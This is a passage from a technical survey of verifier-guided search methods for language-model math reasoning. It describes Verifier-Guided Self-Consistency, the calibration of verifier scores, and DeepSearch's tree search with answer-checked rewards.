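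Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, build a complete method on random selection. The language model proposes a next step, and the method accepts it with probability

(V · Q̂)^α,

where V is the estimated probability that the step is correct and Q̂ is the estimated probability of reaching the right answer afterwards. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes several solutions in this way and takes a majority vote on the answer. The exponent α sets how much the method trusts the verifier. Steps with V · Q̂ of 0.72 and 0.45 differ in acceptance probability by a factor of 1.6 at α = 1 and by a factor of about 10 at α = 5.

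Fadeeva and colleagues report that their method has higher average accuracy than beam search, voting and other baselines, using three language models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and five sets of problems. The main verifiers were trained on data from MATH's training problems, so the other four sets test them on problems from other sources. One theorem shows that, if the scores are exact, a step accepted within the first five proposals has exactly the probabilities the method aims for. But the method exhausted its five proposals in about 46% of steps even at α = 1.

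The method also works best if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the partial solutions with a score of 0.7 lead to the right answer. Calibration alone would not help beam search much, because beam search uses only the order of the scores, and correcting them all with the same increasing function leaves that order unchanged.

A calibrated score is not an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A score of 0.5 could mean that the language model solves this kind of problem correctly half the time, or that the problem is unlike anything in the verifier's training data. A verifier that is calibrated on the base model's samples may also not be calibrated on the partial solutions that a search selects. Yu and colleagues suggest using uncertainty measures to detect verifier failures, and have since proposed a search method and value models that take uncertainty into account.

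### Search with checked answers

Search has fewer value errors to amplify when it can check full answers. *DeepSearch*, by Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), uses Monte-Carlo tree search without a learned value network to train a language model on mathematics problems with known answers. The search completes solutions and scores them +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is not. This score plays the same role as a checkmate in AlphaZero's search. The search passes it back to the earlier steps, with less weight for steps further from the end.

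If none of the new solutions is correct, the method trains on the wrong solution that the language model was most confident in. This focuses training on the model's overconfident mistakes, which more samples from the same model might only repeat. To save computation, the method runs the full search only on problems that the model solves in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, and it stores correct solutions for reuse.

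The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on several mathematics benchmarks. Wu and colleagues report that this was the best result for a reasoning model of its size at the time, and that it took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than prolonged training without search. Only the final answer is checked, so a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning still earns +1. The approach also requires problems whose answers a program can check, which excludes much of what people ask language models to write.
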